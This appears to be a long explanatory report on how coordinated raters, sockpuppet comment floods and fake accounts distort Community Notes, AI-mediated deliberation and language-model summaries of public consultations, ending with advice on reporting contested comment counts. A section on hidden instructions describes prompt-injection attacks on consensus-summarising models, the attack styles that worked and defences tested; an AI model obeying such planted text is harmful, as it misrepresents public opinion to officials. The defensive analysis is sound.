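Raters can also keep helpful notes from being published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters coordinated against helpful notes with a particular leaning, the software published none of those notes, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

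X tries to remove raters whose judgements often conflict with the final result. In the simulations, this filter worked well until about 12% of raters were marking down every helpful note they saw. Beyond that point, these raters changed the results so much that their own ratings no longer looked wrong.

Truong's percentages are compatible with the finding that ten ratings can be enough, because ten ratings move one borderline note, while Truong and colleagues examined the suppression of a whole category. X's data included about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 20% would mean about 230,000 accounts. The simulations left out several of X's safeguards, and the software withheld 30–40% of the helpful notes even without any bad raters.

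Small numbers of real people can have a large influence too. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that rerunning X's scoring without the 10,000 most active raters substantially changed which notes counted as unhelpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that polarised ratings after a note's publication help explain why some notes later disappeared. Committed partisans can produce the same patterns as a coordinated group, so a result that depends on a few accounts doesn't prove cheating.

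*Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally stated what bridging guarantees. The safe-majority rule shows how many false votes a result can withstand, but a bridging score has no equivalent number. Researchers have to find its weak points by simulation, and they may not have found them all. Agreement across groups is still better evidence than a raw count when the likely threat is a crude flood from one side, but it is much weaker evidence when the attacker has studied how the other side votes.

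### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes can only score statements that somebody has already written. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind, is designed to write a statement that a whole group will accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system for drafting group statements with participants in Britain, typically in groups of five. Each participant privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading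 drafts. The participants then ranked the drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the group ranked again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. The comparison with human mediators used 439 of them, in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

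The process also changed some opinions. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the two sides' shares on a question growing by about eight percentage points on average. This did not happen in a separate test where people only read one another's opinions. The first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, about 29%. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%.

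All of these participants were recruited, most through an online research platform. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, selected a further 200 to match the British population. Nobody could join a group by opening another account. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the system can help a small group of real people, but they don't test open participation. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must represent the population and contribute in good faith.

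Open participation could be a serious problem for such small groups. One person with two accounts would hold a third of the places in a group of six. The election method satisfies "independence of clones", which prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote but doesn't stop one person from voting through several accounts. The extra weight given to minority views after criticism might also reward someone who used a fake account to dissent, though nobody tested this.

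In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the difficulty of combining wide participation, an equal say for everyone and careful discussion, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. An AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. They say that this approach needs testing in real settings, and that simply enlarging one group might produce short, bland statements.

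Dividing people into tables would make the seating method important. If 100 of 1,000 participants were false and the organiser seated everyone at random at tables of ten, each table would have one false member on average. If people chose their own tables, the same 100 accounts could fill ten tables and control an entire cluster.

Other follow-up work questions how much deliberation demands of participants and whether it should aim at agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and explores AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would save honest people time, but it would also make false participants easier to run. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate. On Volpe's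 reading, Habermas didn't say that discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already asked whether agreement is a good aim in their 2024 paper. They pointed out that a group statement can describe a continuing disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

### Coalitions that flood the arguments

In a traditional deliberative poll, a random sample of people read balanced material and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. In an online version, participants might supply the arguments themselves, and software would choose which arguments each voter saw. A coalition could try to influence that choice without casting extra votes.

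*Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) modelled this with 1,000 simulated voters. The software showed each voter up to 20 arguments from each side, ranked mainly by how many people had endorsed them. Voters could also link one argument to another as support or rebuttal, and an argument gained rank from the endorsements of the arguments it linked to. Every argument carried labels for the reasons it contained. The main measure was coverage, the share of all the reasons submitted so far that appeared in a voter's list. Without manipulation, coverage was about 0.81.

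The researchers tested coalitions of 50 to 250 members, or 5% to 25% of the voters. In one strategy, members linked their arguments to the most popular one on their side. This changed the rankings but had no significant effect on coverage, because the promoted arguments still contained a normal variety of reasons.

In the other strategy, every member submitted an argument with the same two labels and linked it to popular arguments on both sides. These near-copies pushed more varied arguments off the list. Coverage fell to 0.65 with 50 members and to 0.34 with 250.

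Giving less weight to links that few people had submitted reduced the damage. Suppose a side has 500 voters, and one of them links their own argument to another that has 50 endorsements. Under equal weights, the voter's argument gains all 50 endorsements. If the link is instead weighted by the share of that side who submitted it, the argument gains 0.1. Coverage still fell substantially under this rule, to 0.73 against 50 coalition members and 0.46 against 250.

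*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) extended the work to about 17,000 runs. The flood again reduced coverage from 0.81 to 0.34 with equal weights, and to 0.44 with the adjusted ones. A coalition whose members backed one another's links to gain weight became weaker instead. A random list of arguments had about the same coverage as the ranked list, and better coverage during a flood. The ranked list had other advantages, such as showing a wide range of reasons nearer the top, and it regained its lead on coverage when a realistic share of the submissions gave no reasons.

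Both simulations assume that the organiser has verified every voter, so nobody has a second account. They show what a coalition of real people could do, but not what one person with unlimited accounts could. Verification also prevents the coalition from growing by adding fake accounts. Most of the comments in the FCC's net neutrality docket were false, a far larger share than the 25% that Alssadi and colleagues tested.

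The adjusted weights in particular depend on verification, because they count people. If someone added 250 false accounts to a side of 500 and had them all submit the same link, its weight would rise from 1/500 to about one third. A coalition of fixed size has to divide its effort between backing links and writing arguments, but a person who can create accounts freely could do both. The simulations also don't show whether a flood would change the decision, because each simulated voter's opinion was fixed in advance.

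### Who is allowed to take part

These scoring methods all work better when each account belongs to a different person. An organiser can leave participation open, invite people at random from a reliable list, or admit only verified members of some group. The choice determines what a result such as "60% support" means.

| | Open participation | Random selection | Verified membership |
|---|---|---|---|
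| Can one person vote many times? | Yes, unless somebody checks | Not if the list is sound | Not if the check works |
| Who are the 60%? | 60% of the accounts that voted | About 60% of the people on the list | 60% of the members who voted |
| What can still distort the result? | False accounts, campaigns, who chooses to join | Who accepts the invitation | Campaigns, low turnout |

Random selection is the only one of the three designed to measure what a wider population thinks. If 200 people are a random sample and 60% of them support a proposal, support in the whole population is probably within about seven percentage points of that. A campaign can't add people to the sample because the organiser decides whom to invite. But if only one in fifty invited people accepts, those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. Matching the sample to the population by age and region corrects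 for differences in those traits, but not for differences in political interest.

The list used for sampling also has to be reliable. If half the accounts on a website are fake, about half of a random sample will be fake too. An organiser needs a list that somebody has already checked, such as an electoral register. X's sampling check helps in a different way, by stopping attackers from concentrating their accounts on a chosen note.

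Random selection is expensive when it includes proper discussion. Syed and colleagues note that deliberative polls usually involve a few hundred people and cost about as much per person as a small conference. Random selection also leaves out nearly everyone with special knowledge. In a town of 50,000, the one engineer who knows that a bridge is unsafe has a 0.4% chance of being invited to join a sample of 200. After several days of discussion, participants' views may also differ from those of neighbours who didn't take part, so the result shows what people might think if they had studied the question.

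Verified membership suits a union, a company or a housing cooperative, where it is clear who should have a say. With a reliable register or an identity credential, each member gets one vote, and the result is exact for those who vote. It is less informative about those who don't. If 10% of a union votes and 60% of those voters support a strike, the organiser knows that 6% of the members support it, but not what the 90% who didn't vote want. Verified members can also form a coalition and flood the discussion with arguments, as in the simulations.

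Open participation is best for collecting arguments, because people with relevant expertise, such as engineers, can join. Some organisers therefore use it to gather ideas and then have a smaller group discuss them. In Austria's 2022 climate assembly, as Gelauff describes, five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants fed into six weekends of meetings. In Taiwan, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), an open Polis conversation about AI regulation produced five opinion groups, and moderators used the results to guide an in-person workshop. Fake accounts couldn't have attended such a workshop, but they could still have influenced which topics came up.

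## How language models distort summaries of many comments

An open invitation to comment brings in more arguments than a small sample would, but also more text to read. The largest dockets are too long for a language model to read at once, and models can overlook material in long inputs. Software therefore usually divides the comments into batches, removes duplicates, groups the rest by theme, counts the themes and writes a summary. A flood of sockpuppet comments can distort the summary at every step, including those that involve no counting.

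### A flood in the pipeline

Suppose an agency proposes to let heavier trucks cross rural bridges, and 1,000 real people comment. Thirty complain about noise at night. An engineer points out that the agency's table of safe loads leaves out timber bridges. Somebody then submits 4,000 machine-written comments, all arguing that the rule will lower food prices.

The software splits the comments into random batches of 100 and has a model list the main themes of each. Without the flood, there would have been ten batches with about three noise complaints each. Now there are fifty batches, and more than half contain no noise complaints. A typical batch has 80 comments about food prices and at most one about noise, so the model may leave noise off every list, although all thirty complaints are still in the docket.

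Removing duplicates would help if the 4,000 comments were identical and the program compared the whole docket. A program that compares comments only within each batch would leave about fifty copies, one per batch, so food prices would still appear in every batch. Neither method catches reworded comments, and a program that removes similar comments may instead merge those of honest people describing the same event, as Bara found.

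Next, a model merges the lists from the fifty batches. The reworded comments may take up several places in the merged list, because one mentions bread, another school lunches and another struggling grocers. The model may also file the engineer's objection under "bridge safety". That label is accurate, but the agency has to answer the point about timber bridges and can't see from the label that anyone made it.

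A flood can also remove a theme from the summary by increasing the total number of comments. If 60 people mention school buses, they are 6% of the original 1,000 commenters but only 1.2% of 5,000. A tool that reports only themes above 5% would include school buses before the flood and drop them after it. When a model then writes the summary, 80% of the comments favour the rule, so the summary will most likely open by describing broad public support.

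The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a pipeline with some protection against these failures. The tool, which uses Google's Gemini models, shuffles the responses, looks for themes in several independent passes and merges the results. It also keeps a separate list of rare themes that could matter to policy, where the engineer's objection should go. Officials then compare the themes with a random sample of responses. Finally, several model runs vote on which approved themes each response mentions.

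The separate list is a good idea, but it's hard to tell how many rare themes the tool misses. On live consultations, the tool supplied 90% of the 749 rare themes on the final lists. However, the officials who approved those lists started from the tool's suggestions and added themes mainly from what they read in the sample. If three people in 10,000 raise an objection and the tool misses it, a random sample of 200 has only about a 6% chance of including any of the three.

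The tool also calculates a confidence interval for each percentage by resampling the responses 1,000 times. In the bridge docket, the interval for support of the rule would be about 79% to 81%. It accounts for chance variation in who responded, but not for the possibility that four-fifths of the responses are false.

### How well summaries cover minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* is the largest test of how well language models summarise public opinion. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Five language models summarised sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it.

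The researchers then trained a small model to imitate those ratings and used it to score 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ran from 0.55 to 0.62, so the choice of model made only a modest difference. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of larger sets, but the first hundred opinions may already have contained most of the common views, so that the rest could add little to a summary.

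To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked each person whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as one that linked tariffs to conversations about race. Those opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

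The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something ordinary, often in uncertain language. An assistant that looks only for unusual content would miss their comments.

The size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain. The scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, though this was much higher than the best general-purpose model's (about 0.20). The scoring model may also rate unusual opinions lower whatever the summary contains, and the random groups can't rule this out. The summarisers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

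All the participants were real, so the study doesn't show what a flood would do. But it suggests how a flood could cause harm, because false comments can make a real majority look like a minority. In the bridge docket, the 1,000 real commenters are only 20% of the total.

A view's share of a summary can be far from its share of the input, even without manipulation. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. Centrist views should have filled about a third of each summary, but they filled between 4% and 22%, depending on the model. The study used news articles rather than comments and didn't vary the mix, but it is the closest available test. No study from 2026 appears to have varied how often one view appears in a set of public comments, kept everything else fixed, and measured how much of the summary that view fills.

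Older methods that don't use language models can cover topics just as unevenly. In a test in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), one such program chose ten statements to represent a larger set. Transport and infrastructure made up 21% of the original statements but none of the ten, while urban planning and the environment made up 16% of the originals and five of the ten.

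*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) warns that models tend to give majority views too much weight when nobody controls the mix of opinions in their input. It proposes selecting a smaller, representative set of opinions before the model writes the summary. This works less well against a flood of sockpuppet comments, because a set that keeps the original proportions also keeps the sockpuppets' share, and a set that gives every view equal space gives an invented view as much as a real one.

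Researchers also disagree about what makes a summary fair. One test in *WARP* (2026) rewards answers whose emphasis matches the true distribution of opinion, and counts it as misleading to give a 10% minority as much space as a 70% majority. Proportional emphasis is reasonable for estimating support when every opinion is genuine, but it is the wrong standard for listing arguments, since it would give the engineer's objection one five-thousandth of the summary. It is even worse for a flooded docket, because whoever sends the most comments gets the most space.

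### Deciding before writing

Combining the commenters' opinions before a language model starts writing can make summaries more reliable. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and so on. A separate formula then found the overall description that conflicted least with all the critics' opinions, and a language model put it into words.

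Some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well when they had to reconcile the reviews while writing, but others did much worse. With the formula, results were consistently good across models, including weaker ones. That consistency would help an agency that changes its model every few months. However, the formula doesn't identify false reviews, so it would include them.

### Instructions hidden in comments

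An attacker may be able to distort a summary without a flood of comments by using prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model will read in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. For example, the attacker might submit a single comment telling the model to ignore everyone else. Public bodies can't prevent this by restricting access, because they have invited anyone to send them text.

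*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested such attacks on opinions from the British experiments with the Habermas Machine. In each test, the researchers gave a model a policy question and usually about five opinions, and asked it to state the group's consensus. They then replaced one opinion with an attack and asked again. They used 62 questions and seven fairly small models from developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral.

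Some attacks instructed the model to abandon its task. Others imitated a finished answer and then set a new task. The attacks used blunt commands, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. The commands and the claims of impossibility worked best, which suggests that the attacks worked more by getting the models to treat a participant's text as instructions than by persuading them.

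A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. The analysis covered 35,521 pairs of statements, one produced with an attack and one without, in which the one without had matched the majority of the group.

| Original statement | Became "agree" after an attack in favour | Became "disagree" after an attack against |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 58% | – |
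| Ambiguous | 79% | 49% |
| Agree | – | 35% |

Summaries of balanced debates were the easiest to change, and those are the debates where a wrong summary is most likely to affect a decision. A changed summary doesn't always mean that the model obeyed an instruction, because in a closely divided group of four or five, replacing one person's opinion with a sincere one on the other side could also tip the result.

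The researchers then added defences to one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The detector, with each opinion reduced to a position and a few reasons | 41.6% |
| Both of these, with a calculator to tally positions | 29.6% |
| Both of these, with training to tally positions before writing | 20.2% |

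The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten percentage points. Almost none of the remaining failures can be due to attack text that the model read. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are poor at calculating a majority, and the two defences that made the model tally positions helped most.

Even without an attack, the model with the full defence reached a different position from the undefended model about 15% of the time. Attackers who know which detector an agency uses can write comments that evade it. A detector that deletes comments may also delete honest ones. For example, it might delete a security expert's comment on an AI rule because the comment quotes an attack to explain the danger.

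These percentages don't carry over directly to a large docket, where one comment is a far smaller part of what the model reads. Larger models may also resist attacks better. But the damage depends heavily on how the software divides the comments. A hidden instruction can spoil only the record of its own comment if the model reads each comment separately, but it could spoil a whole batch if the model reads 100 at a time. Fifty comments with hidden instructions, scattered at random, would reach about 32 of the bridge docket's fifty batches.

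### Britain's Consult tool

British government departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult to help officials read them. Consult suggests a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then marks which themes each response mentions. A dashboard shows how common each theme is and lets officials read the original responses. DSIT's *Consult*, the public record of the tool, gives the job title of the official responsible for the tool.

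The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people checked the themes that the tool Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers. The main measure was the F1 score, which falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult marks themes A and B and the reviewer marks A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

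That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels before giving their own. Someone who spends a median of 19 seconds on a response may well leave a doubtful label unchanged. The two scores also may not be comparable, because they come from different phases of the evaluation, and experts gave feedback on the themes between those phases.

When the Department for Transport tested its own tool for labelling responses, the tool scored 0.93 against labels that officials made by correcting its output, but 0.75 against labels that people made without seeing its output. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's labels may not explain the whole gap. When the tool had to identify themes on its own, it found 124 of the 165 that people had found, and only half of its suggestions matched a human theme. The rest could be themes that people missed or thought unimportant,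 or ones the model made up.

Consult's mistakes had little effect on the ranking of themes. Replacing its labels with the reviewers' moved themes by half a place on average, and none moved more than three places. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) also found nearly identical rankings in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with an F1 score of 0.76. But the benefits evaluation's ranking test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. This makes sense for checking the main findings, but the test can't show how Consult handles a rare objection. Reviewers also added almost three times as many labels as they removed, so Consult was more likely to miss a theme than to invent one.

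Consult also processed responses from a campaign website, separately from the main consultation. In the first phase it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator calls these results encouraging but doesn't explain the jump, and the later score is misleading without the earlier ones. Neither department's evaluation was designed to test the effect of flooding a consultation with false responses.

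### American agencies and the courts

US agencies are also building tools to sort comments, according to Lee's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Another, at the Department of Transportation, uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn agency actions that involve AI. Agencies must show that their decisions are reasoned, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it generally isn't possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Speakers at an event covered by Government Executive (2025) had already warned that relying too heavily on AI could lead to poor decisions and lawsuits. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency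 questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to defend.

Some of these warnings are about more ambitious uses of AI than sorting comments. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that rules written by language models may be especially vulnerable in court. Sorting is less of a change, since agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise large numbers of comments, as another Notice & Comment post points out. According to that post, AI changes the speed and scale of the delegation.

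When comments are being sorted, the greater legal danger seems to be a missed objection. If nobody passes on the objection about timber bridges, the agency can't answer it, and it matters little whether a contractor or a model missed it. Van Oostrom's worry is also easier to address here than it sounds, because an official can check whether a comment contains the argument the summary attributes to it without knowing how the model works.

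Proving that an agency considered the comments is harder. Participants in a discussion described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* repeatedly raised this problem. One suggested having software sort the comments while officials still review their substance. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, would prefer that agencies not use AI in rulemaking at all, but because they already do, it recommends ways to reduce the harm.

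### A safer order of work

An assistant summarising the bridge docket should list the arguments before it counts anything. The 4,000 comments about food prices then become one entry, or a few, and the engineer's comment becomes another. To avoid losing the engineer's point in a broad theme, the assistant can merge two arguments only if one reply from the agency would answer both. Timber bridges and tired drivers are both safety concerns, but they need different replies.

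Each entry should list the reference numbers of the comments that make the argument, preferably with the relevant passages. A reader can then catch an invented argument by looking up the comments. If an investigator later shows that 3,000 of the food-price comments are false, a program can use the reference numbers to remove them and recount, without a model reading everything again.

A model can label each comment's position and arguments, but ordinary code should count the labels. A phrase like "most commenters" should be based on that count, not on the model's impression of the comments. Someone still has to check the labels, because wrong labels will make the count wrong.

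The software should treat every comment as data. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside comments helps, but isn't enough. The model that reads the comments should not be able to send messages, change files or open links. It should handle one comment at a time and fill in a fixed form with fields for position, arguments and supporting passages. A program should reject anything that doesn't fit the form. The model that writes the summary can work from the completed forms, but it needs the same restrictions because some attack text may still get through in quoted passages.

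People should check a random sample of the labels and record their own answers before they see the model's. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. In the bridge docket, though, about 240 of those 300 would come from the flood. Sampling the suspect cluster and the other comments separately is better, because a model that reads repetitive letters perfectly may still misread varied ones.

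To help find rare objections, the model should also be able to mark a comment as fitting none of the listed arguments. Consult's human reviewers had this option and used it for 4.5% of responses, but Consult itself did not have it. At that rate, people would need to read 4,500 responses in a consultation of 100,000. That would take about 24 hours at 19 seconds each, and probably more because unusual comments take longer to read.

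Some agencies may be unable to do even this. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An agency with so few staff should have them read the comments that fit no theme before they recheck the many letters about food prices.

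## What the assistant should report, and when it should name no outcome

In the docket of 1,000 comments, 700 oppose the proposed rule, and 400 of those 700 form a suspect cluster. Software can list the arguments and count the positions, but even after careful sorting, the assistant still has to decide how to treat those 400 comments in its answer.

### Four policies

| Policy | What the user would read |
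|---|---|
| Count everything as filed | 70% opposed the rule |
| Exclude what looks suspect | Commenters were evenly divided, 300 to 300 |
| Ignore counts and report only arguments | The arguments, with no figures |
| Report every argument once, with counts including and excluding the cluster | The arguments, then 70% opposed as filed and 50% without the cluster |

Counting everything as filed is simple, and anyone can repeat the count. The assistant accuses nobody, and a prejudice against awkward English can't change the total. But this policy rewards whoever files the most comments. It can also mislead, since an assistant that has noticed the cluster but reports only the 70% figure is withholding something the user would want to know.

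Excluding suspect comments makes sense when the evidence is overwhelming, as when somebody files 200 comments as "Test User 1" to "Test User 200". With weaker evidence, exclusion can easily make the estimate worse. If 250 of the 400 comments are false, real opposition is 60%, and the 70% and 50% figures are equally far from it. Removing the cluster therefore improves the estimate only if more than 250 of its comments are false, and that is rarely possible to establish from the text alone.

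Listing the arguments without counting comments removes most of the incentive to send copies. This suits an agency lawyer who only needs to know which points require a reply. But if 300 residents tell their council they don't want a quarry, a list of arguments leaves out how many people object. A reporter who gets no figure from the assistant may also take the total from the docket page, which has no warning about the cluster of suspected copies.

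Under the fourth policy, repeating an argument doesn't give it more weight, and the assistant still reports how many comments there were. The answer is longer and harder to quote, and it includes a suspicion that may be wrong.

### The case for giving both counts

The argument for the fourth policy has five premises:

1. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it or how often.
2. Readers often have a good reason to ask how many people hold a view.
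3. The assistant can't tell how many comments in the cluster are false.
4. Any single figure for support therefore depends on an assumption about the cluster.
5. The reader can test that assumption better than the assistant can, or has more right to choose it.

If all five hold, the assistant should list each argument once and give the count under each assumption.

Arguments, unlike testimony, can be judged without knowing who made them, so the list has to mark claims that depend on the speaker's own experience. Whether the user needs a count depends on their purpose. Someone looking for errors in a cost estimate doesn't need one, so the assistant can leave it out.

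The third premise is sometimes false. If an attorney general has shown that 160 comments used stolen names, the assistant should remove them, name the investigation, and report the new count. The fourth premise follows from the third, but it may not matter much when one side has a huge lead.

The fifth is the most doubtful. An agency is in a better position than the assistant because it has server records and is legally responsible for the decision. A member of the public can't check anything and may pick the figure they like. But the assistant can't check either, so picking a figure for that person would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

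Someone could also exploit the policy by planting crude fake comments on the other side to make it look dishonest. Suppose real commenters oppose a rule by 700 to 300, and a supporter adds 400 obviously fake opposing comments. Opposition is 79% with the planted comments and 70% without them, so the supporter hasn't lowered it below its true level. The trick works better if the fakes resemble genuine comments, because the assistant may then include real opponents in the cluster. The assistant should therefore say which features define the cluster and check whether a slightly stricter or looser definition changes the result.

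### Casting doubt on real people

The fourth policy can harm honest commenters. If 240 of the 400 comments are genuine, a report that gives the count without those 400 puts 240 honest people under suspicion. An official who dislikes their opinion could quote the lower figure as a reason to ignore them.

The assistant can reduce the risk of wrongly accusing people by describing the comments instead of the people who posted them. For example, it can report "400 comments that arrived within a few hours" rather than "400 likely fakes", which is an accusation. It should give the innocent explanation next to the suspicious one, and use the same settings to search both sides for clusters. An openly sponsored letter campaign needs no second count just because its letters match. On a small forum, where everyone can tell which eight accounts the assistant means, it should send the details to the moderators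 privately.

The alternatives also harm real people. Excluding comments is worse for the same 240 people, because it removes them altogether. Counting every comment as filed protects them, but if the other 160 comments are false, it understates the share of the 300 people who support the rule.

### Leaving the choice to the reader

When the assistant reports two figures, it should also say what would have to be true for each conclusion to hold. Otherwise, a reporter on a deadline could fairly complain that the figures don't answer the question.

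In the 1,000-comment docket, the opponents outnumber the supporters unless all 400 suspect comments are false. Even if 50 of the opponents' other comments are also false, they keep their lead unless at least 350 of the 400 suspect comments are false. These thresholds are more useful than "between 50% and 70%" because the reporter can judge whether it is believable that almost nobody in the cluster is real.

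If the reporter has room for only one number, the assistant can offer "700 of the 1,000 comments filed opposed the rule", which is true whoever sent them. The assistant should warn the reporter that changing "comments" to "people" would make the sentence false.

### A model report

Suppose the rule would require a doctor to be present whenever a rural clinic is open. A good report on the docket might read:

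> Opponents argue that small clinics couldn't hire enough doctors and would have to shorten their hours (comment 14), and that the agency's cost estimate leaves out weekend shifts (comment 212). Supporters argue that nurses working alone have faced emergencies beyond their training (comment 31). Hundreds of opposing comments say that a similar rule closed three clinics in the next county, but they all appear to repeat one leaflet, so this is a single unconfirmed report. Of the 1,000 comments, 700 oppose the rule and 300 support it. Among the opposing comments, 400 arrived within a few hours of each other and make the same points in the same order. This suggests that someone organised them, but it doesn't show that any are false, and a membership drive could produce the same pattern. The same search found no similar group among the supporting comments. If all the other comments are genuine,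 between 50% and 70% of commenters oppose the rule, depending on how many of the 400 are genuine. If up to 50 other comments on each side are also false, the range is 45% to 74%. Opponents would lose their lead only if nearly all of the 400 were false. This review did not check names, internet addresses or the clinic closures, and the comments don't show what people who didn't comment think. The agency could contact a random sample of the 400 people named and ask whether they sent the comments. The next county's health department could say whether the clinics closed, and why.

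The survey could settle who has the majority even if most people ignored it. Assuming 50 of the opponents' comments outside the cluster are false, they need only 51 genuine comments within it to stay ahead. Suppose the agency contacts 100 of the 400 commenters in the cluster at random and 25 confirm their comments. Even if the other 75 comments are all false, at least 17% of the cluster, or nearly 70 comments, are very likely genuine. A lack of replies would not prove that the comments were false, though. The agency would also need contact details from an independent source, such as the electoral register.

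### An overconfident report and an evasive one

An overconfident assistant might write:

> The public opposes the rule by 70% to 30%, despite a flood of bot comments.

The docket shows the views of commenters, who may not represent the public. Nobody has established that software sent any of the comments. If fake comments flooded the opposing side, the 70% figure overstates opposition. "After removing 400 fake comments, opinion is evenly divided" also claims more than the evidence supports, and it may do more harm because it sounds like the result of an audit.

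An evasive assistant might write:

> Commenters expressed a range of views. Some submissions may not be authentic, so it is impossible to tell how much support there is.

These two sentences are nearly useless, although nobody could prove them false. They leave out every argument, the size of the cluster, and the fact that opponents lead or tie however the 400 comments are counted. They would fit a docket with 990 comments against a rule and 10 in favour just as well, and they would please anyone who wanted the agency to ignore the comments.

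### A rule for naming an outcome

The assistant should name an outcome if the result is the same under every plausible treatment of the suspect input. Otherwise, it should name no outcome and report which assumption the result depends on.

To apply this rule, the assistant needs to know how the forum reaches a decision. In the small debate, three suspect accounts raise support for deleting an article from 42% to 53%. On a forum that decides by simple majority, those accounts determine the outcome, so the assistant shouldn't name one. On Wikipedia, both figures are well inside the rough range for "no consensus". If the arguments are about equally strong, the assistant can recommend that result without deciding who is behind the three accounts.

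If there is one suspect cluster, the assistant only needs to count the comments with the whole cluster included and again with it removed, because every other possible count lies between those two. If both sides have suspect comments, the assistant should count with all of one side's suspect comments removed and all of the other's kept, then do the reverse.

An assistant may be able to answer one question firmly from a docket but not another. Suppose the body that invited the 1,000 comments had promised to adopt the rule only if two-thirds of the genuine commenters supported it.

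| Question | Range, allowing for 50 other false comments on each side | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do most of the comments filed oppose the rule? | 70% | Yes |
| Do most of the genuine commenters oppose it? | 45% to 74% | It depends on whether nearly all of the cluster is false |
| Do two-thirds of the genuine commenters support it? | 26% to 55% | No |

An assistant could report that the rule had failed to get the support it needed without saying which side had more real people.

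Wikipedia's essay on closing discussions recommends similar wording. When it is arguable whether a discussion reached a consensus against a change or no consensus, and either result would leave things as they are, the closer can write that there was "not enough support to make the change". The essay also suggests acknowledging a heated side dispute and stating that it doesn't affect the result. An argument about sockpuppets can be such a dispute. If there are several options and no clear winner, the most cautious way to close is to state the relative support for each and leave the next step to the participants.

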